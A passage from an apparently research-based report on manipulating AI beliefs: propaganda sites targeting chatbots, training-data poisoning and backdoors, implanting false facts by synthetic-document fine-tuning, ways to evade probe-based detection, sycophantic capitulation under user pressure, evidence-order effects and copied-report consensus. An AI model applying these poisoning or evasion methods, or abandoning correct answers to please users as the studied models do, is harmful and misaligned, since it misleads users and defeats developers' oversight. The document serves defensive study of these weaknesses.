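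| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Propaganda narratives about Ukraine | Under 10% |

The choice of questions probably explains most of the differences. GDI looked for data voids, and it counted contested claims as well as false ones. Greene and Shapiro generated their questions automatically from propaganda and from ordinary news, and the rate was even lower for the questions based on news. Answers that presented the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it more than half the time. Most users will therefore rarely see a Pravda story, but a chatbot may well repeat one to someone who asks about a subject that only such sites cover. That could be enough for an attacker with a narrow goal, such as discrediting one local politician.

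The evidence that propagandists are trying to influence chatbots is stronger than the evidence that they have succeeded. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under American, British and EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the documents set out plans for imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks intended to influence search engines and chatbots. A project for Germany was to include about 200,000 web pages. The agency created at least three sites resembling Wikipedia before a hosting company blocked them.

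### State media in training data

Some state propaganda has reached the collections of text that developers draw on to train models. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, reports that Common Crawl, a public web archive that feeds many training sets, held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This is still a tiny amount, since each monthly release of the archive contains roughly two billion pages, and developers filter the archive before training on it.

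DFRLab couldn't test whether any model had learned from those pages. It gave a model the first sentence of an article and checked whether the model completed the rest. This works best on a model that hasn't been further trained as a chatbot. The largest suitable one, Llama 3.1 405B, learned from text that ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an older article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that made a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine and had entered the archive at least 17 times. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Reproducing an article also doesn't show that a model believes it, since models can reproduce fiction too.

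*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that such material changes what models say. It reports that about 3.1 million documents in the Chinese-language part of a large public training set, or 1.64% of that part, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

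The researchers then further trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted articles answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Training on unscripted state news or random Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so 6,400 documents would probably have less influence on a model already trained on a lot of it.

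Commercial models behave as one would expect if this happens on a larger scale. Waight and colleagues report that people who compared the models' Chinese and English answers to the same political questions rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. These comparisons are correlational, and the differences may arise because, for example, people who write in Chinese think better of China. The researchers believe that the influence has so far been mostly unintended. A government that controls its press to influence its own citizens may unintentionally shift a model's prior too.

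### About 250 documents for a backdoor

Controlled experiments can show how much text an attacker would need. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models would then be hard to poison because they learn from so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

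Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. When the training data included 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed when the data included only 100.

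The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The attacker's 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model. Under the old assumption that an attacker must supply 0.1% of the training text, the attack would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Hidden behaviour of this kind, which appears only after a trigger, is called a backdoor. It isn't a belief, because a model that writes gibberish after a certain phrase doesn't believe anything false. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 articles could convince a model that there are secret weapons laboratories in Ukraine, although DFRLab cites it as evidence that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers. Ordinary text never mentions the trigger phrase, so nothing in the clean data contradicts what the poisoned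 documents teach. Thousands of accurate documents contradict a false claim about a famous event, and the more there are, the more false documents an attacker probably needs. There may be almost no documents that contradict an obscure claim, so data voids are a weakness in training as well as in search.

The backdoor might also disappear before the public uses the model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and earlier studies have conflicting results on this. In a separate experiment, they gave a model a backdoor that switched its writing from English to German. The backdoor gradually weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

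### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can implant a claim in a language model by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. In synthetic-document fine-tuning, they first write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, including the claim's background and consequences. A language model then generates thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers written as if this world were real, and the target model is trained on them. Some researchers hope to make AI systems safer by using this method to control what they believe, but an attacker could use it too.

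In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in models, mostly Llama 3.3 70B, to test how deeply the models held them. They trained on 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim.

The researchers first tested whether the model relied on the false claim when answering related questions. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. They then tested whether the model stuck to the claim when challenged. They told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim was true, and had another model argue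 against the claim over four turns.

Finally, the researchers examined the model's internal activity with truth probes, which are simple statistical classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones by how the model represents them. They used ordinary probes, trained on general knowledge, and stricter probes whose training examples included other implanted claims. They ran the stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

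| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly survived | Missed every one |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly survived | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived | Detected |
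| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Detected |

The blatant falsehoods were the ones that models did not fully adopt. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. The results for false recent events are weaker than they look, because the model found many of these claims plausible before training. The true events were often surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in the false versions they hadn't happened.

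The probability the original model gave the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in outcome between claims on most of the tests. This roughly fits Bayes' rule, under which the same evidence produces a stronger final belief when the initial belief is stronger. Training on more documents also strengthened the false beliefs. Most claims began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the blatant falsehoods gained the most from the full 40,000. For one of these, 80% of the model's answers agreed with the falsehood after training on 40,000 different documents, compared with 50% after repeated training on 2,000.

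The researchers also tried stating the false claims in the model's instructions, using the most convincing wording they could find. The model applied most of the claims when answering related questions, and ordinary truth probes classified them as true, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. Later input can outweigh instructions, whereas fine-tuning changes the prior that the model brings to every conversation. *AlphaEdit*, a technique that rewrites the parts of a model associated with a fact, performed poorly throughout. A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained models to absorb claims from their instructions more deeply. This worked better than instructions alone, but the models still gave up the beliefs when presented with an argument against them.

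Extended reasoning did little to weaken the model's belief in the fine-tuned claims. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, examine its own knowledge for contradictions. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer it noted that people commonly recommend 350°F for cakes, but still settled on 450°F. Larger models held the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. The researchers suspect that current training doesn't teach models to question what they firmly believe, so later models could be better at rejecting such claims.

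The content of the documents mattered more than their apparent source. Replacing the people and institutions in them with famous ones, invented ones or none made no clear difference. A propagandist who can get documents into the training data may therefore not need to attribute them to a reputable source. However, a warning about the source strongly affects how models use a page they find while searching. Training on paraphrases of a single text was enough to make the model repeat a claim when asked directly, but the model applied the claim to related questions much more often after training on many kinds of document. A network that copies the same article across many sites would probably be better at getting models to repeat a claim than at changing how they reason.

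These experiments assume an attacker with much more access than someone who posts web pages. Half of the documents in the final round of training supported the false claim. A dishonest contractor who supplies fine-tuning data could perhaps arrange that, and so could someone who alters an open model and publishes it under a trustworthy name. The Pravda network can only add pages to a vast archive and hope that developers use them.

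### When clean data strengthen poisoned data

Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned training examples had little or no effect on their own but created a backdoor when mixed with clean ones. Adding more clean examples to a fixed number of poisoned ones made the backdoor stronger. When the researchers instead fixed the total number of examples, the effect peaked at an intermediate mixture and almost vanished when all the data were poisoned.

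The clean examples were most effective when they had the same task and format as the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger and the unwanted trait. This suggests that the model learns from the contrast. Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model as a possible explanation, and elementary statistics gives the idea. To measure what a trigger does, one compares cases with it and cases without it. If there are k cases with the trigger and m without, the precision of the comparison is proportional to

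k × m / (k + m)

This quantity is zero with 100 poisoned examples and no clean ones, because there are no clean examples to compare the poisoned ones with. If the number of poisoned examples stays at 100, it rises to 50 with 100 clean examples and to 90 with 900. If the total is fixed at 400 examples, it is 36 when a tenth are poisoned, 100 when half are, and zero when all are.

When clean examples far outnumber poisoned ones, the expression is nearly k, so only the number of poisoned examples matters. That resembles what Souly and colleagues found, although training a language model is much more complicated than comparing two averages.

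A developer who suspects poisoning therefore shouldn't rely on adding clean data of the same kind. Unrelated data weakened the effect in Clarke and colleagues' experiments but did not remove it. The German backdoor did weaken under further clean training, but in that case the model had already learned the backdoor from the poisoned text before it saw the clean text.

### Checking sources, filtering and testing

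The simplest defence is to record where each document came from and leave out known propaganda sites. This would remove Pravda's own pages but not copies of them on other sites. Blocking known government and news sites would have left in place 88% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that users of X attach to misleading posts, so claims can reach a training set through sites that no developer would block. A list of known sites would also miss a newly launched imitation encyclopedia.

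Developers can instead judge the documents themselves, removing duplicates, low-quality text and suspicious content. Suppose a training set has 100 million documents, of which 1,000 are poisoned, and a filter removes 99% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones. Ten poisoned documents remain, probably too few for the gibberish backdoor, but the filter also removes about a million clean documents. An attacker who planted 25,000 poisoned documents would still get 250 through.

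A well-written article with one false date is harder to filter out of training data than gibberish. Some harmful training data contain nothing false. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on old-fashioned names for birds gave some models a 19th-century persona. Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model a secret response that never appears in the training data. Filters also can't restore what is missing, so where censors have removed criticism of a government from the web, deleting the propaganda still leaves a one-sided record.

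If poisoned text gets into the training data, the developer can still test the finished model. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often exposed the implanted claim. This worked partly because the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often, and an attacker could write documents that didn't. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a special tag made models much less likely to identify the claim when asked what false information they had learned.

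Truth probes are harder to evade by careful wording, but ordinary ones classified most of the implanted claims as true. Stricter probes detected the blatant and subtle falsehoods but missed the plausible events, which a propagandist would most likely choose. The researchers also trained the stricter probes on claims they had implanted and knew to be false, whereas a defender doesn't know what an attacker has planted. A probe may also be detecting only that a claim came from synthetic text, though the researchers tried to rule this out by implanting some true claims.

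A defender who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can compare it with the fine-tuned version. In a small model, Slocum and colleagues found that the difference between the two versions' internal activity revealed the subject of the implanted claim, even when both processed unrelated web pages. Mixing enough ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened this signal. The comparison also fails if the false text was in the original training data, because no clean version exists.

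Backdoors need a different kind of test, since a backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. To detect political slant, a developer can ask the same question in several languages and look for disagreement, as Waight and colleagues did, but this misses a falsehood that the model repeats in every language.

Once a test has exposed a false belief, the developer has to remove it. DFRLab argues that this requires a complete and very expensive retraining. That seems too pessimistic, because if fine-tuning can replace a true belief with a false one, it can presumably do the reverse. But the developer has to know which belief to correct, and even one round of fine-tuning on a subject can make a model bring it up where it doesn't belong.

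Alyukov and colleagues recommend supporting good journalism and research on neglected subjects. An accurate article about the Armenian laboratory would help no matter which side is right about the Pravda network, because chatbots could find it by searching and later models could learn from it. However, it would have to be published before people start asking about the laboratory, and reporters can't rebut a false story before someone invents it.

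## Arguing a language model out of a correct answer

A user who can't change a model's training data can still try to argue the model out of a correct answer. With current models, success depends mostly on how hard the user's claim is to check. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, with extended reasoning switched off, in scripted conversations where a user insisted three times on a wrong answer. The models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts, but in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles that take several clues to check.

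### From a flat Earth to the 2026 tests

Xu and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in 2023 with *The Earth is Flat because...*. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) describe the method in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. A model answers a question from a standard test, and an adversary then spends several rounds trying to persuade it of a prepared false answer. Logical-sounding arguments generally worked best. Models can still occasionally be persuaded that the Earth is flat. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a conversation in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 resisted the idea until the user made accepting it a matter of trust between them, and then agreed.

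Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, repeated the experiment with six models, none of them among the strongest available. They asked 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a remark was hateful. GPT-4o then wrote up to four rounds of messages arguing for the false answer, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. GPT-4o-mini kept its right answer on 72% of questions, while Llama 3.2 3B did so on only 3.5%, with most of its changes coming in the first round. Larger models were not always more resistant. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 kept its right answer on 49% of questions, compared with 33% for the 72-billion version.

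These models did far worse than the ones Yang and colleagues tested on facts. They were older and mostly smaller, and they faced a persuader that argued for the false answer, whereas Yang and colleagues' scripted user mainly insisted on it.

The researchers also varied how the persuader presented the messages, and no variation worked on every model. On general knowledge, claiming to be the model's supervisor reduced Llama 3.3 70B's resistance from 45% to 32%, but increased Mistral 7B's from 9% to 27%. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing which model they are targeting.

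People who state how sure they are tend to become harder to persuade, so Huang and colleagues asked the models to give a confidence score with each answer. This made the models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. The researchers then tried two defences on questions where persuasion had changed the model's answer under at least one condition. The table gives the share of questions on which persuasion failed.

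| Model | No defence | Asked for confidence, no defence | Told to keep correct answers | Fine-tuned to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 46% | 95% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 27% | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33% | 22% | 60% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% | 19% | 42% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 11% | 39% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 16% | 25% | 12% |

Fine-tuning on 400 examples made GPT-4o-mini almost impossible to argue out of a correct answer. It barely helped the Llama models, which improved more with a one-line instruction. But every argument in the test supported a false answer, so a model that ignored every argument would have scored 100%.

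The confidence scores usually fell round by round before a model changed its answer, which could give a developer early warning. But asking for the score can itself weaken the model's resistance. In the tests of false notices described earlier, asking agents to rate a notice made them act more safely, so the effect of such questions is hard to predict. The order of the questions also mattered in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, where models gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether researchers asked for the likelihoods before or after the prior and posterior.

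### Repetition, claimed expertise and disapproval

An attacker with no new evidence can exploit four weaknesses in how a model weighs what it reads.

| Weakness | What the attacker does | What it should be worth | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Makes the same claim again | Almost nothing after the first time | Repeat a message word for word |
| Claimed expertise | Writes "I am a physician" | Little, unless the claim is hard to fake | Send the same message with and without the credential |
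| Disapproval | Objects without giving a reason | Little, unless users object mainly to wrong answers | Object to every answer, right or wrong |
| Order | Chooses what the model reads first | Nothing | Present the same documents in two orders |

Suppose a puzzle asks which of five pets the Dane owns, and the model initially considers each pet equally likely. A user who is right 60% of the time says it is the dog. The model should become 60% confident in the dog and stay there when the user repeats the claim. If it treats each repetition as independent evidence, its confidence rises to 90% after the first repetition and 98% after the second.

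In Yang and colleagues' conversations, repeated objections had less effect than the first one. Of the wrong or unsupported positions that models held at the end, 84% first appeared right after the user's first objection and only 7% after the third. A model that kept its answer after the first objection usually kept it through the rest. Repeated documents may be more dangerous than repeated objections. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) cites experiments in which repetition reversed which source a model preferred, and others in which paraphrases of one claim outweighed independent support.

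The evidence on claimed expertise is mixed. Across all their tasks, Yang and colleagues found that models gave in to plain insistence 15.0% of the time, compared with 12.9% when the user first appealed to authority, popularity or another fallacy, and 13.2% with an emotional opening. Huang and colleagues' supervisor helped the persuader against some models and hurt it against others. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes a useful way to separate the effect of claimed expertise from that of disagreement alone. A user tells the model that its diagnosis is wrong, and the researchers vary only the opening, from "I disagree with your diagnosis" to a claim to be the chief physician in the specialty.

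Yielding to disapproval is the form of sycophancy that matters most here. In one of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' tests, a user answered Llama 3.1 70B with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. The model's accuracy on 1,000 trivia questions fell from 73% to 40%. The user objected to every answer, right or wrong, so the objection carried no information and gave the model no reason to change its answer. Real users may be more discerning. If they question 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a model that is 73% sure of its answer should become only 47% sure when questioned. That is a good reason for the model to check its work, but not to adopt whatever answer the user prefers.

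### Giving in when checking is hard

Yang and colleagues measured how hard a claim was to check by counting the fewest clues needed to refute it. They wrote pairs of questions about the same puzzle, so that both questions came with identical clues. Models adopted the wrong answer 6.4% of the time when one clue refuted it, and 48% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16.

Most of these models gave in mainly on questions they couldn't reliably answer. On the hard puzzle questions, a model gave in 3.5% of the time when it could reliably solve the question before anyone objected, and 35.5% of the time when it could not. Following a confident user on a question the model can't answer is sensible if users are usually right, as in the example of the Dane's pet, but it becomes a weakness when an attacker picks the question.

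Letting the models work out the answer removed the problem on these puzzles. With reasoning at maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 solved every hard puzzle question it finished, up from 70%, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98%, up from 24%. Neither then adopted a wrong answer in any conversation about a puzzle or a set of equations. The researchers tried this on only two models, but it requires nothing except more computing time.

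More reasoning can't settle a question that has no checkable answer. All eight models often endorsed users' personal choices, doing so in 77% of conversations overall, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so about 90% of the time with or without reasoning. On contested policies, how often models endorsed the user's side depended on their training. Grok 4.3 did so in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 51.4%.

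### The order of the evidence

A Bayesian reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Suppose the purchasing agent, 20% confident that the supplier is insolvent, reads a bad credit report with a likelihood ratio of 4 and a record of prompt payment with a ratio of ½. If the credit report comes first, the odds go from 0.25 to 1 and then to 0.5. If the payment record comes first, they go from 0.25 to 0.125 and then to 0.5. The agent ends up 33% confident either way.

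Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe a formula from the economist David Grether that shows how this can go wrong:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Bayes' rule sets both α and β to one. An agent with a β below one underreacts to every report, but the order of the reports makes no difference as long as α is one. If α is not one, the agent reweights its old belief at each step, including the effect of everything it has already read. If α is ½ and β is one, later reports count for more, so the purchasing agent ends up 41% confident of insolvency when the bad report comes first and 67% when it comes last. If α is above one, earlier reports do.

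Cheng and colleagues used trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, to test whether the order of evidence affects a model's verdict. They split each trial into separate pieces of evidence and showed them over three rounds to a model playing the court. The prosecution's strongest evidence came first in one version and last in the other. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, convicted more often when it came first, even when the researchers told them to follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues think the models discount weak evidence that conflicts with a view they have already formed.

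An agent that decides early can be manipulated through the order of evidence even without this bias. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases when the prosecution's best evidence came first and in 22% when it came last. The two courts had read different evidence by then, so the gap isn't an error in updating. In the supplier example, a perfect Bayesian is 50% confident after reading the bad report first and 11% confident after reading the good one first. If it cancels contracts at 40%, a rival can get the supplier's contract cancelled by making sure the bad report arrives first.

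Trial evidence is also hard to reorder, since testimony and the cross-examination that undermines it may not make sense when separated. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) avoids this problem by placing one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among nine neutral items, which stay in the same order. Four of the model versions tested, including both modes of Qwen3, changed their stated belief more when the evidence came first.

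Belief updating can also get worse as an interaction goes on. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games against an opponent of unknown type, and used simple classifiers to read each model's estimate of that type from its internal activity. Under Bayes' rule, each move should change the log odds by the log likelihood ratio. The correlation between the actual changes and the correct ones fell to less than half its starting value by round 10, and by the third turn in two more complicated games. Late evidence also moved the models' estimates less than it should have.

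The classifiers recovered the opponent's first and latest moves most easily and the middle ones least easily. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an adversary could exploit this by cooperating at first, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end.

A developer can make the order of the reports irrelevant by having the model judge each one in a separate conversation and multiplying the ratios in ordinary code. This suits only independent reports, because the model can't notice when one report exposes another as a forgery. If the reports aren't independent, the agent can read the file in two orders and treat a large difference between its answers as a reason to wait. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating* also describes training a model to give the same answer whatever the order of the reports, which mainly improved its consistency.

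### Changed belief or compliance

Arguing with a model doesn't change its parameters, so it will usually return to its original answer in a new conversation. The changed answer lasts while the argument remains in the model's context, or longer if the agent saves it to memory. Even within the conversation, a model may give the answer the user wants without treating it as true.

To avoid being misled by polite wording, Huang and colleagues ignored the model's reply to the persuader. After each round, they asked a separate yes-or-no question, read the answer from the probabilities of its first word, and left the exchange out of the conversation that followed. This method can detect a shift in the model's answer even when the model verbally rejects the argument. It is less effective at detecting mere compliance, because the persuader's messages are still in the conversation when the model answers.

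One sign of compliance is a concession that doesn't last. Yang and colleagues included users whose mood changed partway through the conversation. In conversations where GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had conceded after the first or second push, they had dropped the user's position by the last turn about 56% of the time.

A better test is to ask the model about what would follow from the false claim. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* distinguishes beliefs that are merely certain from those that many other beliefs depend on. The shape of the Earth is one of the latter, because navigation, time zones and astronomy all presuppose it. If a model agrees that the Earth is flat but then correctly explains why it is night in Tokyo when it is noon in London, it has probably complied without changing its belief. The tests of implanted facts similarly asked a model that believed ovens should be hotter to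 write code for an oven.

Researchers can also examine an open model's internal activity. In four of Sobotka and colleagues' five tasks, the estimate they recovered from this activity was more accurate than the one the model stated. If a classifier like theirs gave the same reading before and after an argument while the stated answer changed, that would suggest compliance but wouldn't prove it, because a model doesn't necessarily use the information a classifier finds. In about 95% of the repeated games, the models would have earned more by choosing the best move for the belief the classifier recovered.

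The distinction affects the choice of defence. Better evidence can correct a mistaken belief, but a model that has the right answer and won't stand by it needs different training. The distinction matters less to the attacker. If the purchasing agent cancels the contract to placate a rival, the supplier loses the order whether or not the agent thought the supplier was insolvent.

### Accepting good corrections

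A model that never changes its answer resists bad arguments but also rejects valid corrections. Telling it how open-minded to be doesn't solve this. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave agents a written list of beliefs, each with a strength from one to five, and an instruction about open-mindedness. Agents told to be more open-minded changed their positions more often, both towards the side that had won an earlier debate and away from it.

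Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to train models to tell the two cases apart. They had two small models discuss trivia questions, with each writing several alternative replies at every turn, so that the conversation branched like a tree. They scored each reply by what it led to:

score of a reply = 1 if its own answer is right, otherwise 0, plus the scores of the replies that directly follow it

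A reply that disagrees can therefore score well if it leads the other model to correct itself. The researchers trained larger and smaller models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should resist and where it should accept. For comparison, they trained other copies only to resist or only to accept. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training | Persuaded of misinformation | Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | Accuracy after |
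|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 73% | 40% |
| Accept only | 86% | 65% | 56% |
| Resist only | 15% | 44% | 43% |
| Balanced | 23% | 73% | 73% |

Training models only to resist persuasion gave the best protection against misinformation, but average accuracy on trivia fell to 44%, with large differences between training runs. Balanced training protected slightly less well but maintained accuracy.

The researchers also built a test in which models should resist a wrong answer in half the conversations and accept a right one in the other half. A model that always changed its answer, or never did, would score 50%. Balanced training raised the average accuracy of three models from 49%, no better than either fixed strategy, to 64%. The trained models still made the wrong choice more than a third of the time.

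After balanced training, models switched when the new answer seemed more plausible to them than their own, largely regardless of how confident the other speaker sounded. This is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule. This behavior should protect against a speaker who merely sounds confident, but a plausible lie about an unfamiliar supplier would still work, because the model has nothing better to compare it with. The training also made a strong and a weak model working together much less sensitive to which spoke first.

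### How people respond to the same arguments

The order in which evidence is presented affects people's judgments too. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites classic work by Hogarth and Einhorn in which people gave too much weight to early evidence in some cases and to late evidence in others. But people and models are often swayed by different arguments.

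*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models with humans using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies, each containing one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply. The models disagreed with the real posters 41% to 46% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. GPT-5.5 came closest, but scored only 0.18 on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement.

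Replies that brought in new material tended to persuade posters, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of posters and 24% of models, though they made up only about 1% of replies. Models gave more weight than people did to personal experience, credentials and cited authorities. These results don't show who reasoned better, because the forum records only whether someone changed their mind, not whether they were right to.

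When the models judged the same replies as outside observers, all eight became harder to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted an argument in 9% of its judgements, down from 38%, but wrongly rejected one in 38%, up from 8%. Asking an agent to assess an argument as if someone else had received it may therefore make the agent less sycophantic, but also more likely to reject valid corrections.

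The models also agreed with one another much more than with people. An argument that works on one model may therefore work on others, and a human supervisor who finds it unconvincing may not expect it to work.

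## False agreement among people and AI agents

Agreement is evidence only when the sources could have disagreed. Suppose the purchasing agent, 20% confident that the supplier is insolvent, finds five accounts that each post a damaging credit report. Each report is four times as likely if the supplier is insolvent as if it is solvent. If five agencies investigated separately, the odds of insolvency rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 4⁵ = 256, and the agent should be 99.6% confident. But if one agency wrote the report and all the accounts copied it, the copies would have appeared whether or not the report was right. They add no evidence beyond the first post, so the odds rise to 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the agent should be 50% confident.

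The attacker in this case exploits the update rule's assumption that the reports are independent, and doesn't need to forge anything or change the agent's prior. The rule itself stays the same, so an agent that discovers the common source can recompute and return to 50%.

The agent usually can't be sure whether the accounts copied each other. Suppose, as before, that an honest agency issues such a report on 80% of insolvent suppliers and 20% of sound ones, and that the agent checks a fixed list of accounts. The table shows how confident the agent should be when every account on the list posts the report.

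| Chance that all the accounts copied one report | Five accounts | Twenty accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 82% | 53% |
| 50% | 58% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Even a small suspicion of copying greatly weakens the evidence. If there is a 10% chance that the accounts were copied, twenty matching accounts are less convincing than five, because even if the supplier were insolvent, twenty independent agencies would all report it only about 1% of the time. Perfect agreement among many sources is therefore a sign of copying, and a careful attacker would let a few fake accounts disagree.

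### Copied news and AI judges

People often fail to make this correction. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites human research on correlation neglect (treating related reports as independent) and on the illusion of consensus. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether language models make the same mistake. They showed four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. The table gives the share of these claims each model accepted.

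| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, with a note that they are one story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% |

The two small models were much more likely to accept a false claim when three outlets carried the same text, and a note saying that the copies had one source made no significant difference. Ten copies persuaded both models less often than three did. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. It accepted 64% of the claims from a single report and none from the labelled copies, although three copies of a story deserve about as much belief as one. Models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note would have made Gemini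 reject true stories too.

Most copying in the news is innocent. In a sample of 200,000 English-language articles, Metales and colleagues found that at least 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. A system that treated all copying as an attack would discard many legitimate articles.

A better defence is to show the model one report from each group of copies. The researchers tested this on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. The defence cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% when the attacker used plain copies, 14% when a language model had reworded them, and 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. The models also accepted fewer true claims, with a drop of 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

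Ordinary text comparison missed every reworded copy, so a second test measured how many of the names in each report were absent from an earlier, similar report. A reporter who has investigated independently usually mentions new people and places. This test caught most of the machine rewrites but only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source as an earlier article. Neither test catches liars who agree on a story and write it up separately.

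### When it makes sense to ignore your own evidence

False agreement can also arise among honest people who reason correctly, if they can see one another's decisions but not the reasons for them. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants. Before anyone considers the tips they have received, restaurant A is 51% likely to be the better one. Each person has one private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The next person's tip for B cancels out the tip she infers from that choice, so she follows the initial odds and goes to A. Everyone after her is in the same position, and all 100 end up at the restaurant that is almost certainly worse.

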